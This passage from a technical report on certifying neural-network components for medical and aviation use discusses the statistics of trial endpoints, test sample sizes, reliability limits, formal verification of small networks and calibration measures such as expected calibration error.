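The statistical plan set endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. To succeed, the trial had to reject the null hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%, each with a 2.5% risk of error. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had the disease.

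| Measure | Null hypothesis | Endpoint | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system's specificity passes under any reading of the criterion, but whether its sensitivity passes depends on the reading. The confidence interval for sensitivity excludes 75%, so the trial rejected the null hypothesis, but the interval extends below 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded the 85% endpoint, but only the point estimate did. An assessor who required 95% confidence in a sensitivity above 85% would have failed the system on the same data.

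The sensitivity estimate also depends on how excluded patients are counted. In the main analysis, the software detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, or 87.4% before statistical adjustment. It could not grade the images of another 33 patients, 10 of whom had the disease. If those 10 count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83.2%. If they count as detected, it rises to 88.0%, which is defensible because clinics are instructed to retest or refer anyone without a result. A further 40 patients had no complete reference grade. In Abràmoff and colleagues' worst case, the software was wrong about all 40 and sensitivity fell to 80.7%. That result would still have ruled out a sensitivity of 75%, but the estimate would have missed the 85% endpoint.

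An almost identical version had scored 97% in a laboratory test, where experts graded the same images as the software and so could not see disease outside the frame. The trial's ground truth was better but still imperfect. Separate scans that measure retinal thickness found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients. The readers had identified only 6 of these patients from photographs, while IDx-DR had flagged 16. In a later Dutch study, the system's sensitivity was 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*.

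Partway through the trial, the organisers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. The protocol had already specified a correction for this, which raised specificity from 89.5% to 90.7%. Success did not depend on results in any subgroup. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian, far too few to show that the system worked equally well for them.

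The FDA's decision summary, in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), also describes a consistency check. Three operators photographed 24 patients ten times each with two cameras. For 23 of the patients, every usable set of images produced the same result.

### What the FDA asks for now

With the authorisation, the FDA created a new class of device and a set of "special controls" that later products in the class must meet. eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, which gives the regulation as of August 2026, lists the measures makers must report, including sensitivity and specificity, with a confidence interval for each. Makers must justify treating several samples from one patient as independent, and they must test how results vary with the operator and the camera. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

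Thresholds therefore differ between products. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022) gives minimums of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity for a system that competes with IDx-DR. A device that scored 86% on both would have met IDx-DR's endpoints but missed this specificity minimum. Test data can also be reused. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) reports that the maker evaluated an updated version on data from the original trial. This saves money and avoids recruiting more patients, but once developers know how one version performed on a group of patients, results from the same group are weaker evidence for the next version.

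The FDA's recent controls are more demanding about how makers design the test. On 11 February 2026 it authorised software that predicts a baby's delivery date from ultrasound images. The order, in Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI* (2026), requires test data independent of the development data and enough cases in important subgroups to calculate results for each. Makers must fix their hypotheses, performance goals and sample size in advance, and monitor performance after the product goes on sale. The controls for retinal software state none of these requirements, although the IDx-DR trial had fixed its hypotheses and sample size beforehand. The 2026 order still doesn't specify how many days off a prediction may be. It requires goals that are "clinically justified" and based on "objective performance measures", so a reviewer can check the measures but has to judge whether the goals are justified.

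FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026), a final order from March on software that helps physicians assess suspicious skin lesions, gives some reasons for not using a single threshold. The agency's advisory panel thought thresholds should depend on the type of lesion, who uses the device and the harm from false alarms, and should be higher for software that works alone. The panel generally favoured laboratory examination of tissue as the ground truth, but some members would have accepted agreement among experts for certain benign lesions, which doctors might otherwise have to cut out just for the test.

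## Showing that the criterion is met

A team can test the sign detector on a sample of cases and draw a statistical conclusion about the rest, or it can check or prove something about every case the criterion covers. Testing works for almost any component, but stricter limits require more cases, and for the strictest limits in aviation nobody could collect enough before approval. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it requires an exact statement of what the component must do, and nobody has written one for recognising a no-entry sign in the rain.

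### Passing by luck

Pai limits the share of images in which the network misses a sign to 0.1 in testing and 0.124 in operation. Suppose a criterion requires only an observed miss rate of at most 0.1 on 200 independent images. A network with a true miss rate of 0.124 will miss signs in about 25 of them on average. But some samples are easier than others, so in about 18% of tests it will miss signs in 20 or fewer and pass, even though it has no safety margin left.

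The criterion should compare the limit with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. If the network misses $k$ of $n$ independent cases, the exact binomial bound at the 95% confidence level is the rate $p_U$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer misses when the true rate is $p_U$. At any higher rate, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. For 20 misses in 200 images, the bound is 0.142, so the test has not ruled out a true rate above 0.124.

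With 200 images, the network may miss at most 16 for the bound to fall below 0.124. A network with a true miss rate of exactly 0.1, which meets Pai's requirement, would pass this test only about 21% of the time. A larger test is fairer, because with 1,500 images and at most 164 misses, a network at 0.124 passes less than 5% of the time, while one at 0.1 passes about 90% of the time (the power of the test).

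### Tests with few or no misses

If the test produces no misses at all, the equation reduces to $(1-p_U)^n=0.05$, which gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_U)}\approx\frac{3}{p_U}$$

For the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, $n$ is 14,978, which the example criterion rounds up to 15,000 approaches. A plan can also permit a few misses if it includes more approaches. The table shows how many approaches each plan needs and the chance that each of two detectors better than the limit would pass.

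| Misses permitted | Approaches needed | Chance of passing at 1 miss in 10,000 | Chance of passing at 1 miss in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% | 97% |

A detector twice as good as the limit will probably fail all three tests. Even one ten times as good fails the shortest test about a quarter of the time. The applicant therefore has a reason to build a detector much better than the limit, or to pay for a longer test.

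The applicant must choose a row before the test. If a team plans for 15,000 approaches but extends the test to 23,700 whenever it sees one miss, a detector exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Why Pai asks for 26,393 images

Pai's figure for the number of test images is almost 18 times the 1,500 above. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

$$n\geq\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

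Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated difference between the measured rate and the true rate, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability that the actual difference exceeds $\varepsilon$. Pai sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and $\delta$ to 0.001.

Part of the difference is that Pai accepts much less risk of a wrong result. The binomial test has a 5% chance of passing a network at 0.124 and a 10% chance of failing one at 0.1. Limiting each of those errors to 0.05%, for a total of 0.1%, would raise the number of images the test needs to about 7,500, which explains a factor of five.

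The remaining factor of about 3.5 arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity with fixed upper and lower limits, whatever its distribution, and so has to allow for the widest possible spread. Results that are either hits or misses vary most when the network misses half the images, which gives a variance of 0.25. At a miss rate of 0.1 the variance is only 0.09, and the binomial test takes this into account. Pai acknowledges that the figure is a pessimistic worst case and that other methods would need fewer samples. An applicant could use a binomial test with a stated power without being less rigorous, although both methods require independent images.

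### Trying again

Teams that fail a test often want to try again. If the network at 0.124 has an 18% chance of passing each time, and the team collects 200 fresh images for each of five attempts, its chance of passing at least once is $1-0.82^5$, or about 63%. An assessor who saw only the successful report could not tell how many attempts the team had made, so the example criterion requires the applicant to report every attempt.

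A criterion can also allow five attempts from the start if it makes each one stricter. If a bad detector has at most a 1% chance of passing each attempt, it has at most a 5% chance of passing at least one of the five. For the limit of 2 in 10,000, each attempt then requires about 23,000 approaches without a miss, instead of 15,000.

Reusing one test set causes a different problem if the team changes the network in response to the result. An unchanged static network produces the same result on the same images every time, so rerunning it doesn't give the team another chance to pass by luck. But if the team knows which 25 images the network missed, it can add similar ones to the training data until the network gets them right. The score might improve to zero misses while the miss rate on real taxiways stays at 0.124. No simple formula can correct for this, because the effect depends on what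 the team learned from the test and how it used that knowledge.

A laboratory can limit the damage by keeping the test images secret and reporting only a pass or a fail. A team told only that its network failed cannot tailor the next one to particular images. The calculation for separate attempts therefore also holds when a single test set is reused, and five attempts at 1% each still let a bad network through at most 5% of the time. This guarantee no longer applies if the laboratory also returns the miss rate or, worse, the missed images.

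### Why theoretical bounds are so loose

EASA asks for generalisation bounds, but those derived from theory are usually useless for large networks. Hoeffding's inequality helps explain why.

To estimate the error of one network to within one percentage point at the 95% confidence level, the inequality requires about 18,400 test images. If a team picks the best of $K$ networks using the same images, the estimate has to hold for all of them at once, and the formula becomes

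$$n\geq\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

For 1,000 networks chosen before the test, this gives about 53,000 images. That is a modest increase, because $K$ is inside a logarithm.

Training also selects one network from many, but the number of candidates is far larger. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and training uses the training images to choose among them. A bound that covers every setting needs about 111 billion images, close to the 124 billion that EASA's classical formula gave for a network of similar complexity. The bound has to allow for settings that memorise the training images and do no better than guessing on new ones, even though training rarely produces them.

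EASA mentions compression as a way of getting tighter bounds. If a team could describe its network in 100,000 bits, using a code fixed in advance, the same formula would require about 350 million images. That is still far more than the 18,400 needed to test one finished network on images that played no part in its training. EASA also tells applicants to verify their anticipated bound on the test data, but almost any test result would be consistent with a bound of 83 percentage points.

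### What counts as one case

All these formulas count independent cases, and 12 images of one approach to a sign are not 12 independent cases. If $\rho$ is the correlation between misses in two images of the same approach, the 12 images tell the team about as much about the average miss rate as

$$\frac{12}{1+11\rho}$$

independent images. At a correlation of 0.1, that is 5.7. A team that filmed 125 approaches and reported 1,500 images would really have the equivalent of about 710, and if the network always missed either all 12 images or none, it would have 125.

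Counting each approach as one case avoids this problem, but approaches to the same sign can also resemble each other. The example criterion allows up to 20 approaches per sign, so 15,000 approaches might include only 750 signs. Suppose misses on the same sign have a correlation of 0.1, under the beta-binomial model used earlier for images. A detector exactly at the limit would then complete all 15,000 approaches without a miss about 20% of the time, instead of 5%. Getting back to 5% would take about 1,380 signs with 20 approaches each. The example criterion should therefore either require more signs or make the applicant show that misses on the same sign are nearly independent.

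### One failure in a billion hours

For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the zero-failure formula requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The sign detector is easier to test because it has to recognise a sign only twice per flight. The next table assumes that 500 aircraft each make four flights a day and record every sign they pass, which gives 4,000 approaches daily.

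| Severity of a missed sign | Limit per sign | Approaches without a miss | Time for the fleet to record them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 2 in 1 million | 1.5 million | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 2 in 100 million | 150 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 2 in 10 billion | 15 billion | 10,000 years |

Testing alone can support the first limit and, with a large fleet, perhaps the second. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes the network during the testing.

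Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, made the general argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined the most obvious ways around it, including fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. But at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

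Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli point out that the whole gain depends on independence, and that confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the original problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would allow. The same objection applies to duplicate sign detectors.

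Some systems can be tested faster than they would run in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and processes it in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. The sign detector can also be tested faster, since a computer can replay a recorded approach much faster than an aircraft can taxi. But somebody still has to record the approaches, and replaying the same ones adds no evidence. Simulated approaches cost less, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that it is then uncertain whether the simulator and the program that scores the results are trustworthy.

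### Is the limit unreasonable?

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends requiring a rate of one failure in a billion hours, even if nobody can test for it. At that rate, the probability that a given critical system ever fails in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, and each aircraft has many such systems. That probability implies about 100 million flight hours over the fleet's entire service life, which is only a thirtieth of the evidence needed to show that the requirement is met.

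They also give a simple formula for the limit of testing. In their model, if an assessor starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without a failure is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The assessor would have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation to have the same confidence in a billion more.

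A good development process is only limited evidence that a product is reliable enough. If ten earlier products of the same process were all reliable enough, and the assessor had no other information, Littlewood and Strigini would put the chance that the next one is also reliable enough at 11 in 12. That leaves a substantial chance that it fails the requirement. The estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the earlier ones, which would be difficult to show for the first neural network that a company puts in a cockpit.

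Some experts respond to these calculations by rejecting failure probabilities for design faults altogether. Others cite the impossibility of sufficient testing as a reason to rely on prescribed development practices, as DO-178C does. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups in 2011. They argued that practices that cannot demonstrate a failure rate leave the assessor with limited confidence, and that it is better to say so. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support, because the limit depends on the system and the budget. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, its strictest safety level, while recognising that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

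### Adding what the assessor already believes

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine test results with earlier evidence, but they normally require a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which few assessors could justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and gives a floor below which the rate cannot realistically fall. Of all the distributions that fit those statements, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

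When no failures occur and the rates are small, the number of cases that supports a limit $p$ with confidence $c$ is approximately

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. The RAND Corporation had used classical statistics to calculate that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the figure rises to 476 million.

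Suppose the goal for the sign detector is a miss rate one tenth of the limit of 2 in 10,000. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the detector meets this goal needs about 4,200 approaches without a miss, one with 50% needs 16,400, and one with 10% needs 28,600. After 10,000 approaches without a miss, only the first assessor would approve the detector. The method is rigorous, but a criterion based on it is objectively verifiable only if the criterion also specifies the prior confidence or how to derive it.

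An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test, so most of the dispute will be about where that confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on conventional safety subsystems that are simple enough to verify, such as one that stops the car. The sign detector's only backup is the pilots. Without further evidence, no amount of testing can support a limit stricter than the engineering goal.

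After 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles to support a limit slightly below the human death rate, even with 90% prior confidence. RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles.

More recent work finds that the method can be less conservative than it looks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates what happens when an assessor is not quite sure that successive cases are independent. As cases without a failure accumulate, confidence in the classifier first rises and then falls towards zero. Confidence falls because a very long run of successes is also what one would expect if conditions had stayed easy throughout. If an aircraft only ever taxis in clear weather, another thousand perfect approaches give little evidence about performance in fog, and may strengthen the suspicion that the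 sample is unrepresentative.

Salako and Muhammad also show why a log should record the type of each failure. If the log records only that a failure occurred, an assessor using the method may conclude that a moderate number of further successes can make up for it. If the analysis separates missed detections from false alarms, the assessor may need a thousand times as many successes, or no number may be enough. In the last case, the assessor had left open the possibility that the classifier never makes one of the two mistakes. If the classifier then makes that mistake, the most favourable explanation of its earlier successes is ruled out.

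### Checking every input

When a component has few enough possible inputs, a team can test them all. This is practical for some components that take only a few numbers as input, but impossible for camera images. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has more than $10^{24{,}000}$ possible versions.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified, open-source models of ACAS X, a planned successor to the equipment that tells pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft. One model advises pilots to turn, and the other advises them to climb or descend. A large table specifies the best advice for each combination of inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The full ACAS X table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but the flight computer that the researchers use for comparison has only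 512 MB. Others had therefore proposed replacing the table with neural networks, which are smaller but sometimes give different advice from the table.

A Safety Net corrects those differences in four steps:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the reference table. There is no separate test set, because the aim is to memorise the table.
2. Run the trained networks on every entry again and compare their advice with the table's.
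3. Store each entry that a network gets wrong, with the right answer, in a small correction table.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest entry. If it is in the correction table, use the stored answer, and otherwise use the network's.

The horizontal system uses 40 networks, each covering 53,792 entries, and the vertical one uses 9, each covering about 4 million. On average, the networks were right on 99.65% of entries in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. The correction tables therefore hold roughly 7,500 and 810,000 entries. Together, the networks and correction tables take up 4.76 MiB for the horizontal system and 222.83 MiB for the vertical one.

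The system agrees with the reference table on every entry, so the guarantee is complete within its scope, and any assessor can confirm the agreement by repeating the comparison. A less accurate network would need a larger correction table, but the system would be equally correct. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's demand for a generalisation bound, since the generalisation gap is zero by construction. Their argument is fair for this task, but only because a complete reference table already exists and the network never has to generalise.

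The memory savings are less convincing. The researchers compare their systems with the 4 GiB table for ACAS X, which is much more detailed than the two tables they reproduce. A plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take up about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets use. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. The approach might still save memory for the full ACAS X, where even a plain list could exceed the available memory, but they have not built a Safety Net of that size.

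### What agreement with a table leaves out

The first gap in the guarantee is that it doesn't cover inputs between the table's entries. The horizontal table has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, or about one every 9 degrees. An aircraft 4 degrees to the left and one 4 degrees to the right may both round to "straight ahead" and produce the same advice. The original systems interpolate between entries, so they might distinguish the two. Damour and colleagues had earlier used formal verification to prove agreement across continuous regions, though only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time until the aircraft are closest. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

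The guarantee also assumes that the table gives good advice. If its designers misjudged how quickly pilots respond, the Safety Net will reproduce their mistake exactly. The two tables simplify real traffic. For example, both aircraft in the horizontal system always fly at 200 feet per second.

The comparison was run on a workstation. If the aircraft's processor rounds numbers differently, a network could give a wrong answer in flight for an entry it got right on the workstation, and the correction table would not contain that entry. The applicant should therefore repeat the full comparison on the aircraft's processor.

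In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised the same concern about proofs in general. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. Bridge builders deal with such errors by making the structure stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no obvious equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that proofs can contain mistakes, and complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a supposedly proven property turned out to be false.

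### Proving a property over a range

Formal verification can cover the gaps between table entries, because it reasons about whole ranges of inputs. Many networks consist of simple units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Take a tiny network with two such units and the output

$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from 0 to 2 and $y$ is required never to fall below 0. A quick method calculates the range of each part of $y$ separately. The first part lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ must lie between −1 and 2. This is true but does not prove that the requirement is met, because the method ignores that both parts depend on the same $x$.

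A more careful method splits the range at the point where the second unit switches on. If $x$ is at most 1, the second part is 0 and $y$ equals $x$. If $x$ is more than 1, $y$ equals $x-(x-1)$, which is 1. In both cases $y$ is at least 0, which proves the requirement for infinitely many inputs.

Every unit that might be on or off within the range can double the number of cases, so fifty such units could produce about $10^{15}$ cases. Practical verifiers combine the two methods, using quick estimates to rule out most cases and splitting only where necessary. Even so, verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

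These tools are still limited. In their 2026 review, Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex, an early verifier that proved ten safety properties of small networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. They conclude that verifiers can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has used them to prove full agreement with a reference table across all its inputs. They also cite a January 2023 comparison in which no tool could both give a definite answer to every question and handle large networks. Newer tools may have narrowed that gap. Image networks pose a more basic problem than speed, because a verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Proofs for these networks are therefore local, covering small changes to particular images but not every image of a no-entry sign.

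EASA also suggests using formal methods to search for inputs that fool the network, so that developers can add these to the training data.

An applicant can use sampling to extend local proofs to other images. If a laboratory draws 300 independent images from the operational domain and proves for each that no brightness change of up to 10% makes the component miss the sign, it can claim with 95% confidence that the same is true of at least 99% of images in the domain. Each proof covers every brightness change in that range for one image, but the claim about other images is statistical and depends on how the laboratory chose the sample.

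The criterion must also define how to count cases where the verifier runs out of time before it proves the property or finds a counterexample. Counting them as failures is the safe choice, but a laboratory with a faster computer will have fewer of them. To get the same verdict from every laboratory, the criterion can fix the verifier, its version and the time limit, or require a record of each proof that a separate program can check.

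## Verifying calibration claims

Most networks attach a confidence score to every output, and other systems may act on it. A component can meet its limit on missed signs and still give the rest of the aircraft unreliable scores. Pai's sign detector only counts detections, but a designer could also use the scores. If they stayed low in heavy rain, the controller could hand the task back to the crew. A cockpit display could flag doubtful signs, and the aircraft could combine the camera's score with a second sensor's reading.

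Combining scores magnifies any error in them. Suppose two sensors on an aircraft each report a sign with a score of 0.9, their errors are independent, and the prior probability of a sign is 50%. The odds of 9 to 1 from each sensor multiply to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If each sensor is right only 70% of the time at that score, the correct probability is 84.5%, and their joint reports will be wrong about 13 times as often as calculated.

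Cima and colleagues treat a network as a sensor that feeds conventional filtering software, and want developers to analyse its calibration carefully before the filter uses its scores. Filters usually also assume that successive errors are uncorrelated. Multiplying the odds from 12 images, each with a well-calibrated score of 0.6, gives a probability of 99.2%, but if the images are nearly identical, the true probability is still about 60%.

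### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if, for every score $s$, the share of correct outputs among those with that score is $s$:

$$\Pr(\text{output correct}\mid\text{score}=s)=s$$

Networks usually compute scores with the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs for all the classes into positive numbers that sum to 1. Softmax does not ensure that these numbers match observed frequencies, even though they look like probabilities.

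Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. The detector in the AI Act example, which has 98% accuracy because it never reports a sign, is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a score of 0.98, but it misses every sign. A calibration criterion can supplement a limit on the miss rate but can't replace it.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A team calculates it in four steps:

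1. Run the model on labelled test cases, and record each score and whether the output was right.
2. Sort the cases into bins by score.
3. In each bin, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct outputs.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

With $n$ cases in bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, the formula is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\big|$$

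where $\text{acc}$ is the share of correct outputs and $\text{conf}$ the average score. The table works through an invented example with 1,000 images and three bins.

| Scores | Images | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 600 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
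| Total | 1,000 | | | | 0.023 |

### Why "at most 0.02" is a poor criterion

A perfectly calibrated model can fail the requirement "The expected calibration error shall be at most 0.02" if the test set is too small. Suppose all the scores are close to 0.9 and the team sorts 1,000 cases into 15 bins of equal size. Each bin holds about 67 cases, so the share of correct outputs in it varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/67}$, or 0.037. The average gap between this share and the score is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which gives a calibration error of about 0.03. The model would meet the limit only about 5% of the time. With 10,000 cases, the calibration error due to chance falls to about 0.009 and the model meets the limit easily.

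The word "bins" is also ambiguous, because the 15 bins could have equal widths or equal numbers of cases. With equal widths, all the scores near 0.9 fall into the single bin from 0.867 to 0.933, and the chance error for 1,000 cases is about 0.008. Two assessors who choose different types of bins could therefore apply the same limit to the same data and reach opposite verdicts.

A model can also pass a calibration test despite being badly calibrated in some conditions. Suppose a detector gives every output a confidence score of 0.9. It is right 92% of the time in clear air, which makes up 95% of cases, and 52% of the time in fog, which makes up the rest. Overall it is right in $0.95\times0.92+0.05\times0.52=0.90$ of cases, so its calibration error is zero. But in fog, where a pilot would most want to know how far to trust the detector, the score overstates its accuracy by 38 percentage points.

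The weighting in the formula causes a similar problem, because a bin with 1% of the cases can add at most 0.01 to the total, even if every output in it is wrong. The limit of 0.02 is also too loose for very high scores. A model that always reports 0.9999 and is right 98% of the time meets it while making 200 times as many mistakes as its score implies. Checking a score of 0.9999 takes about 30,000 cases at that score without an error, by the same binomial calculation as for missed signs.

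### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a model gives half the cases a score of 0.88 and is right on 98% of them, and gives the other half a score of 0.92 and is right on 82%. Suppose also that equal-width binning puts both scores in the same bin. The average score and the share of correct outputs in that bin are both 0.90, so the measured calibration error is zero, even though every score is off by 0.10.

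Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can hide calibration error but cannot add to it, if the sample is large enough for chance not to matter. They also proved that for any choice of bins, and any model whose scores vary continuously from 0 to 1, there are data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

They also found the effect in practice. They recalibrated an image network on the large ImageNet collection and measured its error on 25,000 other images. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins but rose with more bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate. Narrower bins leave less room for cancellation, but they also hold fewer cases, which increases the chance error. A measured value alone therefore doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

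Kumar and colleagues propose making the model's scores coarser. Their method fits a smooth correction, divides the corrected scores into bins with equal numbers of cases, and then outputs only the average corrected score in each bin. If a model can output only 100 different scores, a team with enough data can check every one.

### What holds for any data

Developers often correct a network's scores by temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a single number fitted on held-out data. With two classes, dividing the raw outputs by 2 lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.81. Scores that differ before temperature scaling still differ afterward, and the same is true of Platt scaling, a closely related method.

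Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that no method with this property can guarantee calibration for every possible distribution of data, however many cases it uses. Their proof implies that any such guarantee, at 95% confidence, must allow an error of at least 0.225. Temperature scaling may work well on a particular data set, but an applicant who claims that it always produces calibrated scores relies on an assumption about the data, which an assessor should ask the applicant to state.

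A guarantee is possible if the team first divides the inputs into a fixed number of groups. Let $B$ be the number of groups, $N_b$ the number of test cases in group $b$, $\hat\pi_b$ the observed share of correct outputs in it, and $\pi_b$ the true share. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the groups satisfy

$$|\pi_b-\hat\pi_b|\leq\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}$$

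where $\hat V_b=\hat\pi_b(1-\hat\pi_b)$. The cases must be independent and come from the same distribution as those in use, but that distribution can have any shape. With five groups, 1,000 cases in one of them, 95% of those correct and $\alpha=0.05$, the margin for that group is 4 percentage points. Exact binomial bounds are tighter. At the same overall risk, they place the true share at most 1.8 points below the observed one.

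The groups can depend on more than the score. "Fog, with a score between 0.90 and 0.98" is as valid a group as "a score between 0.90 and 0.98", as long as the team defines it before looking at the test data. The fog example would fail a check on such groups.

### When a test can find miscalibration

*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical test that assumes a model is calibrated and rejects that assumption if the data contradict it. The test sorts the cases into bins of several widths, corrects for the error that chance alone would produce, and rejects the model if the remaining error is too large at any width. In simulations, it found errors that a test with fixed bins missed even with more data. These errors alternated between too high and too low over short ranges of scores.

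Any such test can miss a miscalibrated model, because the true share of correct outputs might swing above and below the score too rapidly for a finite sample to reveal. Lee and colleagues proved that if an assessor assumes only that this share varies continuously with the score, then for every test with a 5% false-alarm rate and every sample size, there are models with a calibration error of 0.1 that the test misses about 95% of the time. For those models, the test works no better than rejecting one model in 20 at random.

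Miscalibration can be detected if the share of cases in each class changes smoothly with the score, but this takes a lot of data. If there is a limit on how steeply the share can change, halving the smallest detectable calibration error takes about 5.7 times as many cases with two classes and about 90 times as many with ten. Smoothness may be a reasonable assumption for a neural network, but an assessor can't confirm it from the test data.

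In their experiments, a smaller measured error did not always lead to a better test result. They recalibrated two networks by the same method and tested both on 8,000 small photographs. The test rejected the network with a measured error of 0.62% and accepted the one with 1.13%. For another network, they accepted a version with an error of 1.84% and rejected one with 1.57%. This comparison is less direct because the rejected version had only a few possible scores and went through a different test.

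Acceptance here means only that the data did not clearly contradict calibration. Small samples pass most easily, as they do in tests of whether data are representative. A certification criterion should instead approve a score only if the data support the claim that it is calibrated.

### Measures that are testable and useful

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a calibration measure should be testable, meaning that a team can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable, meaning that a small value implies decisions based on the scores are close to the best possible. Expected calibration error is actionable but not testable, for the reasons above.

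Another measure, the distance from calibration, has the opposite weakness. It is the average amount by which the scores would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. Suppose three quarters of a set of images contain a sign, and the model gives the probability of a sign as 0.749 when there is one and 0.751 when there isn't. Changing every score by 0.001 would make them all 0.75, which is perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001. But a controller that alerts the crew at 0.75 or above would be wrong about every image.

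Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error, which checks whole ranges of scores. Let $S$ be the score for an event, such as the presence of a sign, and let $Y$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{cutoff}}=\sup_{I}\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-S)\,\mathbf{1}\{S\in I\}\big]\Big|$$

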